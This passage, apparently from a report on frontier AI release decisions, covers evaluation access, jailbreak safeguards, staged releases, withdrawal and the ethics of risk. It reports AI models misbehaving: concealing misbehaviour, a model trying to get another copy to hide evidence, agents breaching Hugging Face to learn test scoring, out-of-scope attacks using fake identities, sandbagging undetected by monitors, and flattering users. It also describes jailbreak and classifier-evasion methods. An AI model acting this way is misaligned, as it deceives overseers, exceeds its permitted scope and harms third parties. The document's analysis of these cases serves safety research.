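The EU Code of Practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. In a week, testers can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. This makes them more likely to miss a dangerous ability, so a pass is weaker evidence that the system is safe.

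Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Testers could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and a long evaluation may delay a release. If the company keeps changing the model during those 20 days, the testers will have evaluated a different version from the one it releases. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems and could already offer AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no company that had given outsiders AL3 access to the internal workings of a closed model.

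METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly good by these standards. OpenAI let it query the finished model and a version without guardrails, and read the model's unedited reasoning. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, this is still only AL1 access to the model. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

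### Ability and conduct

Suppose evaluators tell a model to break into a practice network, and it succeeds. This shows that the model can break into similar networks, but not what it would do if a customer asked it to fetch a file that turned out to be password-protected. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* calls what a model can do its capabilities and what it is likely to do its propensities.

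As models become more capable, they can cause more kinds of harm, so companies have to rely more on evidence about how the models behave. A model's behavior alone can also stop a release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

METR focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because it thinks a lack of ability is the more important limit on a catastrophic loss of control for current models. It also saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI told it about other incidents, including the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A good result on a test of conduct is therefore hard to interpret without deep access to the company's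 internal systems.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models work as research assistants in a realistic simulation of an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also studied whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, since good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if a model knows it is being tested.

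People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Leicht observes that if a model schemes under certain conditions, people who are already worried focus on the scheming, while sceptics focus on the conditions and say the testers prompted the behaviour. He would like tests for loss of control to put more weight on what models tend to do without such prompting.

### What the remedies leave untouched

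A safety margin works best against errors whose size evaluators can estimate. In AISI's hacking tests, the larger token budget raised the horizon sevenfold, so a company that could afford only the smaller budget might set its threshold at a seventh of the level it considers dangerous. A margin can also allow for progress between tests. AISI found that horizons measured with the smaller budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A company that tests its newest model every six months would therefore need a margin of

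2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4

If progress were 60% faster, as AISI found for the past year's models when it used the larger budget, the margin would have to be about 4. But a margin doesn't protect against a danger that nobody tested for, and it is hard to set when a model has reached the test's maximum score.

Testing a model without its filters and safety training keeps evaluators from mistaking a refusal for an inability. They can still underestimate the model if they give it poor tools or too few tokens, or leave out a relevant task. This testing also reveals little about how the customers' version will behave, so evaluators have to test that version separately.

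Retraining a model for the test can bring out abilities that ordinary instructions don't. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that earlier researchers recommended retraining after it worked on models built to hide what they could do. Retraining may work less well on a model that learned to hold back by itself. Evaluators also need examples of good work to train the model on, which they may not have for a new kind of weapon. Retraining doesn't fix a test that is too short or has gaps in its coverage, and because it changes the model, the retrained version is poor evidence of how the original will behave.

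Periodic retesting can catch dangers that appear after release, when people have built better tools or tokens have become cheaper. It can also check an earlier forecast. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that small improvements on it were unlikely to be dangerous. It later tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated that model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. But evaluators who repeat the same tests will keep missing the same dangers, and outside testers who get only a week each time may never be able to design better tests.

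## Releasing with safeguards, limited access and the power to withdraw

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed a threshold, much like the later CB-1, for helping people with basic technical training get weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had judged the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below this threshold. But according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, so it added them and kept testing.

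If Opus 4 had been below the threshold, the safeguards would have wasted some computing power and blocked some innocent requests, and Anthropic said it might then remove them. Leaving them off a model above the threshold could have been far worse. Anthropic still needed something like a passing result, because it had to conclude that Opus 4 didn't require the stricter safeguards of the next level up.

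In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company strengthened its safeguards before it had a firm answer, and by September it had concluded that the model was Critical.

Once a company treats a model as dangerous, it has to ask what people could still do with the model, and what the model might still do by itself, with the safeguards in place.

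### How testers judge safeguards

Anthropic designed the Opus 4 safeguards mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help it is meant to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject. Separate AI models called classifiers read the requests and the answers, and block those that would help someone make a biological weapon. To train the classifiers, Anthropic described which uses were forbidden, borderline or clearly acceptable, then generated examples of each. Slower, more accurate classifiers check conversations afterwards, which shows how often the first set missed something.

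The simplest way to test safeguards like these is to attack them with a fixed set of requests and count the refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who fails can try again, so a refusal rate measured one request at a time can overstate the protection.

OpenAI therefore also uses automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model succeeds at a given "attacker budget" only if it withstands every attempt in that budget. This test is closer to what a company needs to know, because an attacker may want only one useful answer.

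Companies also pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Before it released Opus 4, Anthropic ran a bounty programme through the security company HackerOne, with the new classifiers guarding an older model. The bounty and other testing turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic found ways to fix them. Bounties bring in people with ideas the company's own staff might not have. But an unclaimed bounty doesn't prove that the safeguards are strong, because the prize may be too small or someone may have found a jailbreak and kept it to use.

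Another measure is how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work would deter a curious teenager but not a government, and the teenager could still use a jailbreak that an expert had published. The estimate can also go out of date. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

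A company therefore needs to know how quickly it can repair its safeguards as well as how hard they are to break. Anthropic watches public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and aims to reinforce its classifiers within days or weeks. If a new universal jailbreak became public four times a year and a company took two weeks to block each one, anyone who followed the right forums would have a working jailbreak for eight weeks of the year.

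How much harm someone could do in those eight weeks depends on what they are attempting. Anthropic's advisers thought that AI would mostly contribute to weapons of mass destruction by helping with long processes that take many rounds of questions, so someone relying on it would need a jailbreak that kept working. But two weeks is ample time to break into a computer network. Safeguards that are adequate for biology could therefore be inadequate for hacking.

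Companies also have to test the safeguards again for each new model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that, in early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only weeks before. OpenAI adjusted what the models would refuse and acknowledged that its stricter limits on cyber requests would hinder some legitimate security research.

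### Why safeguards can fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, in the hope that one will stop what another misses. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. If all three miss the same attacks, the share is 1 in 10, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

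Failures can go together simply because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose that experts make 10% of the attacks and get past each safeguard 55% of the time, while amateurs make the other 90% and get past each one 5% of the time. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attacks overall:

0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1

But the share that gets past all three is now

0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.017

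This is 17 times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all the successful attacks come from experts, who are probably also best able to do serious harm.

Safeguards can also share weaknesses. If a company trains all its classifiers on one list of forbidden subjects, they will all tend to miss a danger that isn't on the list. At first, Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. A different kind of safeguard, such as checking customers' identities, is more likely to fail for different reasons, since cleverly wording a request doesn't help someone pass an identity check.

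The best way to find out how well safeguards work together is to attack them all at once. The jailbreak results in the Astra system card measure the model alone, without the classifiers used in the public version. OpenAI says those classifiers make jailbreaking much harder, which is very likely true, but nobody can calculate the combined protection by multiplying separate results.

### Claude Mythos Preview and a limited release

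A company can also lower the risk by limiting who has access. In spring 2026 Anthropic found that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover thousands of security flaws in operating systems and web browsers. According to an article in Westword, it postponed general release and gave access to about 50 organisations that manage critical infrastructure, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. The organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws before criminals or hostile governments had anything similar.

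Limited access gives defenders a head start. If they repair a flaw in April and people install the repair, an attacker who gets an equally capable model in October can't exploit that flaw. It also makes misuse easier to notice, because the company knows every customer and can watch each one more closely.

But limited access leaves out many people who need protection. A small hospital uses the same kinds of software as a large bank and is less able to defend itself. It benefits when someone else repairs a shared operating system, but that doesn't fix flaws in its own patient database. When Anthropic tried to give more organisations access, the White House objected. Limited access also does nothing to prevent theft of the model or misuse by an approved organisation's employee.

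Anthropic later released Fable to the public and Mythos to approved organisations. Fable's safety depends mainly on its safeguards, while that of Mythos depends more on how well Anthropic chooses those organisations.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra much more widely, although it had rated the model Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although Astra had not succeeded against fully hardened targets.

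OpenAI released the model in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme got it first, on 3 September, and paying customers and developers were to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version would help with defensive work such as checking code for flaws but would not create exploits. Only a small group of testers had access to the strongest cyber functions.

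OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered high-risk. It added a monitoring system to deal with unauthorised actions by the model itself. The system reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools. If it detects something suspicious in ChatGPT, it can pause the task and ask the user to review it. For developers who connect to the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

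The company considered Astra its best-behaved model so far. After the Hugging Face breach, it had built a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

Before Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulation for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed such an attack, outside the scope of its task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated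 reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to spell out what was in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

OpenAI's test suggested that Astra respected limits better than its predecessor, while AISI's suggested that it was worse at this. Both results could be right for the situations tested. OpenAI based its test on a past incident and had also used lessons from that incident to improve the model's training, so Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of misconduct without learning a more general rule. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

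AISI measured the 29.2% rate after switching off the classifiers meant to block this kind of activity, and in a scenario that most customers' tasks don't resemble, so it is not an estimate of how often the public version attacks anyone. In the same scenario, the rate would be about 0.3% if the public safeguards stopped 99% of these attacks, and about 6% if they stopped 80%. AISI's test doesn't show what share they would stop.

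The result still matters for the public version, because switching off a classifier doesn't give a model new inclinations. The public Astra may well be willing to do the same things, and its safety would then depend heavily on the classifiers and monitors around it. AISI said the main limitation was that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. The rate without safeguards in a real setting could therefore be higher or lower.

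The monitors may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Astra was following instructions, so it may never try this in ordinary use. But the monitors exist for cases where the model's training has failed, and in those cases it might try to evade them without being told to.

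In December, after Astra's release, AISI published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it had built without any deliberate weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, with safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical success cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The results suggest that a failure of the safeguards would be more serious than Irregular's tests had indicated. They don't prove that the models could break into any well-defended company, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

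### Release begins inside the company

The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no ordinary customers. OpenAI had removed the guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model to test their hacking abilities. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how the models broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and data, including answers to the test. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored.

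Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to an aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test.

Internal use is risky for other reasons too. Staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public one, and a malicious employee or a thief could misuse those versions. Companies also use their models to write code for later models, so a misbehaving model might introduce flaws into its successors or the experiments that test them.

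A company therefore needs to apply some of its release criteria when staff first use a model. OpenAI began to do this with Astra. After the model passed its alignment check, OpenAI initially restricted access before offering the model more widely to staff as a coding agent. It encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored all work in which the model used tools, with an alert system that called in people who could stop it.

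Outside testers need similar precautions. AISI also had an incident that summer, while testing models that included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off Sol's classifiers and given the agents live internet access so that they could work more like human attackers. OpenAI reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use that access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the limits of the test, some directed at real people and organisations. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and later published an account of the incident.

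### Noticing a problem and withdrawing the model

Withdrawing a hosted model is useful only if the developer notices the problem soon enough. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas, encouraged people's anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

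The update had passed OpenAI's checks. It scored well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery and went ahead. It later said this had been the wrong decision. It thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people often reward agreement. The user comparison was a poor check on this training because it also relied on users' approval.

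The reversal was quick because the fault was obvious to users and OpenAI still had an earlier version to go back to. But hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week, so many may have received bad advice in those few days. A subtler fault, such as slightly wrong advice about drug doses, might have lasted for months. Withdrawal also becomes harder as customers come to depend on a model, and going back to the previous version doesn't help if it has the same fault.

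Companies can also withdraw a model from their own staff. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI took the model out of internal use, improved its safeguards and brought it back. The public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

Delays like that make it harder for other developers to learn from an incident. Doctors' reports to a national system revealed the problem with RotaShield, the withdrawn rotavirus vaccine, but AI developers have fewer duties to report. California's law requires the largest developers to send the state regular assessments of the risks from internal use, but companies can file these privately, and the assessments don't have to meet any minimum standard of safety. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought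 that even the Hugging Face breach seemingly wouldn't count as reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

### Why open weights need a stricter test

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor the model's use, repair the model or withdraw it. Before publishing, the company therefore has to ask whether the risk would be acceptable if determined users removed the safeguards.

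A developer can try to build protection into a model's weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well on open-weight protein models, removing dangerous abilities while leaving others intact, but that the protection might not survive retraining. The developer should therefore test the model as published, then retrain it as an attacker might and test it again.

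The developer also has to allow for better set-ups, like the one that greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on software flaws. If someone finds one for a hosted model, the developer can respond with new limits, but published weights need a larger safety margin from the start.

The risk from an unsafe model can depend heavily on how long people use it. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster for each year that people can use it. If the developer notices the danger and withdraws the model after a month, the total risk is about 1 in 12,000. If people go on using downloaded copies for five years, it is about 1 in 200, or 60 times as high.

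The risk a release adds also depends on which models people can already download. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a downloadable model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities will appear between January and April 2027. Keeping the strongest cyber functions from the public may therefore give defenders only a few months to repair their systems.

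## Ethical review of a release

Even if a company managed the unlikely task of working out exactly how much risk remains after testing and safeguards, it would still have to decide whether releasing the model is ethically permissible. The size of a risk doesn't determine who may impose it, on whom, or for whose benefit. For example, a surgeon and a mugger might each expose someone to a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from a knife wound, but few people would judge them alike.

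The three main answers to these questions lead to different conclusions in a case like this invented one. A company wants to release a model that 100 million people would use. The model would speed up medical research enough to save 500 lives a year. It would also add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic that kills 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people, more or less at random. The expected toll is 80 deaths a year, and each person's added risk of dying is 1 in 100 million a year. Everyone accepts these figures.

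### Weighing total benefit against total harm

The simplest answer is to release the model because 500 is greater than 80. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls this the dominant approach in risk analysis. A risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total harms, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Safety regulators' cost-benefit methods use the same idea. Koessler and colleagues think that limits on risk also lean towards it, because such limits concern outcomes and general welfare more than individual liberty.

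The best argument for this rule is that it saves the most lives in the long run. In one of Hansson's examples, a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Road accidents are so common that chance variation averages out, and compulsory belts really will save about 100 people a year. The epidemic, by contrast, has a 99% chance of never happening over ten years and a 1% chance of killing 80,000 people, so nobody will ever observe the expected 80 deaths a year. A government that applied the rule to thousands of decisions could still expect chance variation to average out across them. But Hansson points out that some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too big for any number of other good decisions to make up for.

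He also objects that the rule ignores who benefits and who bears the risk. A polluting factory may benefit Sweden as a whole while its neighbours bear nearly all the health risk and get little of the money. Similarly, the 500 people the model saves each year may mostly live near good hospitals, while the epidemic could kill anyone.

Fairness can lead to more deaths, though. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical plant. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to send the repairman, out of respect for his rights. Venting the gas instead would kill about nine more people on average. The AI release is easier to defend than sending in the repairman, because it spreads the risk thinly and the company doesn't pick out a victim. Refusing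 to release the model would also lead to 420 more deaths a year on balance, and the people the release would have saved deserve consideration too.

### The right not to be put at risk

Most people think they have a right not to be killed, however useful their death might be to others. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. If any chance counts, it is wrong to release a model that might kill someone, but it is also wrong to drive through a town. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

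The model would easily pass a rule that ignored risks below 1 in a million a year, but such a rule has two problems. First, Nozick observed that people who believe in strict rights think that stealing even a pin violates them. If no certain harm is too small to count, it is hard to see why some probabilities of harm should be. Second, a cut-off for each act lets risks add up, since 100 releases like this one would together reach 1 in a million.

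Another solution is to allow the risk and compensate the victims. At the British value for a death prevented, compensation for 80,000 deaths would be about £107 billion, and somebody would first have to prove that the model had contributed to the deaths. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds significant practical problems with both solutions, and concludes that the problem of paralysis seems fatal to the right against risk-imposition unless someone can justify a particular cut-off.

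Asking everyone for consent leads to the same problem, because each of 8 billion people would have a veto. Asking what reasonable people would agree to may not settle the question either, because they differ about risk. Some would accept any risk whose expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, while others would refuse any avoidable chance of a catastrophe.

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what can override it. Requiring that each person gain more than she risks would be too strict, because a stranger's driving does nothing for the people he might run over. But if they drive too, everyone can gain from the exchange. People can also trade different risks, as when someone who lives beside one factory uses the products of another that pollutes somebody else's air. Such a system could still put nearly all the danger on a lower class that is only slightly better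 off than it would be outside society, so Hansson adds a requirement of fairness. A risk is acceptable if it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

Some people exposed to the model's risks will never use it, such as a farmer with no internet connection. Under Hansson's rule, the company has to justify exposing her in particular, and the surplus of 420 lives doesn't do that. The company might argue that the new medicines will reach her. If they won't, it could license them cheaply in poor countries, or pay for disease surveillance where it has few customers. Requiring this justification is more useful than a veto because it gives the company something to change.

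The weak point of Hansson's rule is the word "system". Nearly any release will pass if the company may count everything the farmer has gained from modern technology, but very few will if it may count only the gains from this model. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it needs specifying. Judging AI development as a whole seems a reasonable middle course, since the companies involved impose similar risks on the same people.

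### Release as an experiment on society

Both approaches assume that the company knows the risks, which it usually doesn't. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of using it. Introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, whether or not anyone intends to learn from it. The flattering version of GPT-4o fits this description well, since OpenAI learned from the public how serious the problem was.

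Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel suggests introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting. He proposes 16 conditions for running such an experiment responsibly, adapted from three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule. Among other things, experimenters should first use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. They should be able to stop the experiment, and should scale it up deliberately. Democratically legitimate bodies should approve it, and its subjects should be able to withdraw. He intends the conditions as a basis for argument, and in his view strong reasons can override any of them.

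The company in the example could meet many of these conditions with laboratory tests, a staged release and careful monitoring. But it couldn't let 7.9 billion non-users withdraw, and no elected body represents all of them.

A gradual release would also teach the company very little about the epidemic. Suppose it runs a one-year pilot with 1% of its users, and the risk is proportional to the number of users. The pilot then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the epidemic. If the company had underestimated the risk a hundredfold, the chance would still be only 1 in 1,000, so the pilot would almost certainly end without an epidemic either way. Small steps are good for finding common harms. For rare disasters, van de Poel's conditions about containing risks and preserving society's ability to recover are more useful.

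### What carries over from medical research

The Belmont Report, written by a US commission in the late 1970s, set out three principles for research on people. Congress had created the commission after the public learned that government researchers had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades. The principles are respect for persons, which requires informed consent; beneficence, which requires a good balance of benefit over risk; and justice, which requires a fair choice of who bears the burdens.

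Consent works to some extent for users, who can read a warning and close their accounts, but not for everyone else. Van de Poel argues that it is often impossible to identify everyone a technology may affect, that individual consent would give each of them a veto, and that the information they would need may not exist yet. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger had suggested letting a group with similar interests and exposure consent on other people's behalf. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous. If so, each member would have a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the result is still consent. He prefers democratic approval, with added protection for people whom a majority might sacrifice.

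When people can't refuse or leave, the other protections have to be stronger. Independent review applies well to AI releases because it mainly requires reviewers who don't gain from the release. Special care for vulnerable people also applies well. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

Stopping rules like the one in Merck's rotavirus vaccine trial can also apply to AI releases, at least for hosted models. Before release, an AI company could publish the number of confirmed incidents at which it would suspend a feature, so that it wouldn't have to choose the number once millions of customers were paying. For the risk of an epidemic, the rule would have to depend on near misses, such as one confirmed case of somebody getting useful help with a pathogen, because waiting for an outbreak would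 be too late.

An AI release needs a broader ethical review than a medical ethics board provides. Under US rules, these boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board can therefore approve a study that is safe for its volunteers without asking how the results will affect everyone else.

### Harms that capability tests leave out

A model can pass every dangerous-capability evaluation and still treat job applicants unfairly, encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it, or put translators out of work.

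In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard (2026) compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to remain in the frameworks companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He calls the risks that are filtered out "orphans".

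Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, graded models' ability to change people's beliefs on the same scale as cybersecurity. The company dropped the category in April 2025, when it limited the framework to catastrophic harms, and left persuasion to its usage policies and misuse investigations. In May 2026, OpenAI restored much of the category as "harmful manipulation" in a document written to meet Californian and European law. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between. During that time the company still dealt with misuse, but without published thresholds or commitments that outsiders could hold it to.

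Emotional dependence falls below the same severity limit. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to it, which was about 1.2 million people out of around 800 million. The figure doesn't show how many of them were worse off. Some may have been isolated already, and a chatbot may have been better than nothing.

Hansson uses three imaginary chemicals to explain why such harms are hard to detect. Each causes a disease in an extra 5 of every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a disease that is otherwise almost unknown, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%, so researchers can detect the increase but can't tell which patients the chemical harmed. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, an increase that researchers can't distinguish from random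 variation.

Harm to a chatbot's users may often be a small increase in a problem that is already common. Suppose that 10% of teenagers would become depressed in a given year anyway, and a chatbot raises this to 10.5%. A trial would need about 58,000 teenagers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few drug companies could afford that, but an AI company with hundreds of millions of users could do it cheaply, for example by delaying a new feature for some of them. An ethics reviewer could reasonably ask for such a comparison before a full release. Where the harm is plausible and the users are young, it may be better to act before there is proof. In November 2025 Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them, after families sued it over teenagers' suicides.

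Discrimination can also be invisible in a single case, because a rejected applicant rarely sees how the software ranked everyone else. In May 2025 a US judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring a collective case against Workday over their claim that its hiring software had screened them out because of their age. Testing whether a model can help make a virus does not show whether it discriminates in this way.

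People can lose work even when everyone uses the model as intended. The employer gains, and the person who loses work may never have used the model. No single release is likely to be responsible, so a company that looks only at its own model's marginal risk will find very little risk of job loss.

Experts take these harms seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. Even if society took pragmatic precautions, they gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These included inequality and unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They judged users and the public most vulnerable, and developers and governance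 bodies such as governments most responsible for dealing with the risks.

The 10% figures need careful reading because "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At the value Britain places on preventing a death, a million deaths would equate to well over ten times $100 billion, so an economic risk could count as catastrophic much more easily. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise expert belief and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% mark.

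### Ethics review in practice

Stanford University has tried to fill the gap that medical ethics boards leave. In Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein traces the idea to an email from a colleague, Debra Satz, about a rejected grant application. Satz had remarked that ethics boards considered risks to the people in a study but not to society.

*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes an ethics review that researchers must complete before they receive money from participating grant programmes. Applicants explain how their research might harm society and what they will do about it, and a panel reads their answers and may ask for changes. The Stanford Daily reported that the researchers behind all 16 projects that the panel wanted revised said they would go through the review again voluntarily, and that 67% said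 it had influenced the design of their research.

These results suggest that researchers will tolerate review. They are weaker evidence that review prevents harm, because they come from applicants' own accounts and nobody followed a comparison group without review. Still, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues drew on five years of running the process in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, which urged the US National Science Foundation to promote something similar in its own grants.

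Stanford's panel has two advantages over a company board. It controls the money, and it sees a project before anyone has built much. A company that reviews a finished model has already spent heavily on it. Organisations sometimes abandon AI systems on ethical grounds, and *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists concerns about job losses and weapons among their reasons. But the people who stand to profit usually make the decision.

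Company ethics boards have a mixed record. Google scrapped an outside AI council in 2019, little more than a week after announcing it, because employees objected to some of the members. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, although its ethics board had advised against even a limited trial. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

Frontier developers' written policies suggest that independent scrutiny is still rare. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve companies assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

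Few companies have asked the public how much risk is acceptable. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for how a chatbot should behave, but it didn't ask them how dangerous a model it could release. Koessler and colleagues cite an older example of setting risk limits with public consultation, the safety goals of US nuclear regulators.

### Delay, capture and disagreement

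In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because patients were dying while promising drugs were still under review. People who die because of such delays are easy to overlook, since hardly anyone can say which patients a drug would have saved if it had arrived a year earlier.

In the invented example, the model would save 420 lives a year on balance, so a three-month review would mean 105 fewer lives saved. If people would use the model for five years, its danger would cause 400 deaths on average over that time. The review is therefore worth the delay only if it has more than about a one in four chance of leading to a change that removes the danger, which is a lot to ask of an ethics board. But this calculation assumes that the estimate of 80 deaths a year is right. If the true figure were 800, the model would do more harm than good, and a three-month delay would save 75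 lives even if the board found nothing.

A review can also delay a release by much less than three months. Reviewers can start while the company is still training the model, just as Stanford's panel starts before the research begins. The company can also give the model to hospitals and medical researchers first, which would secure much of the benefit with far fewer users. Similarly, after the protests, the FDA began approving some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, on condition that the companies finished their trials.

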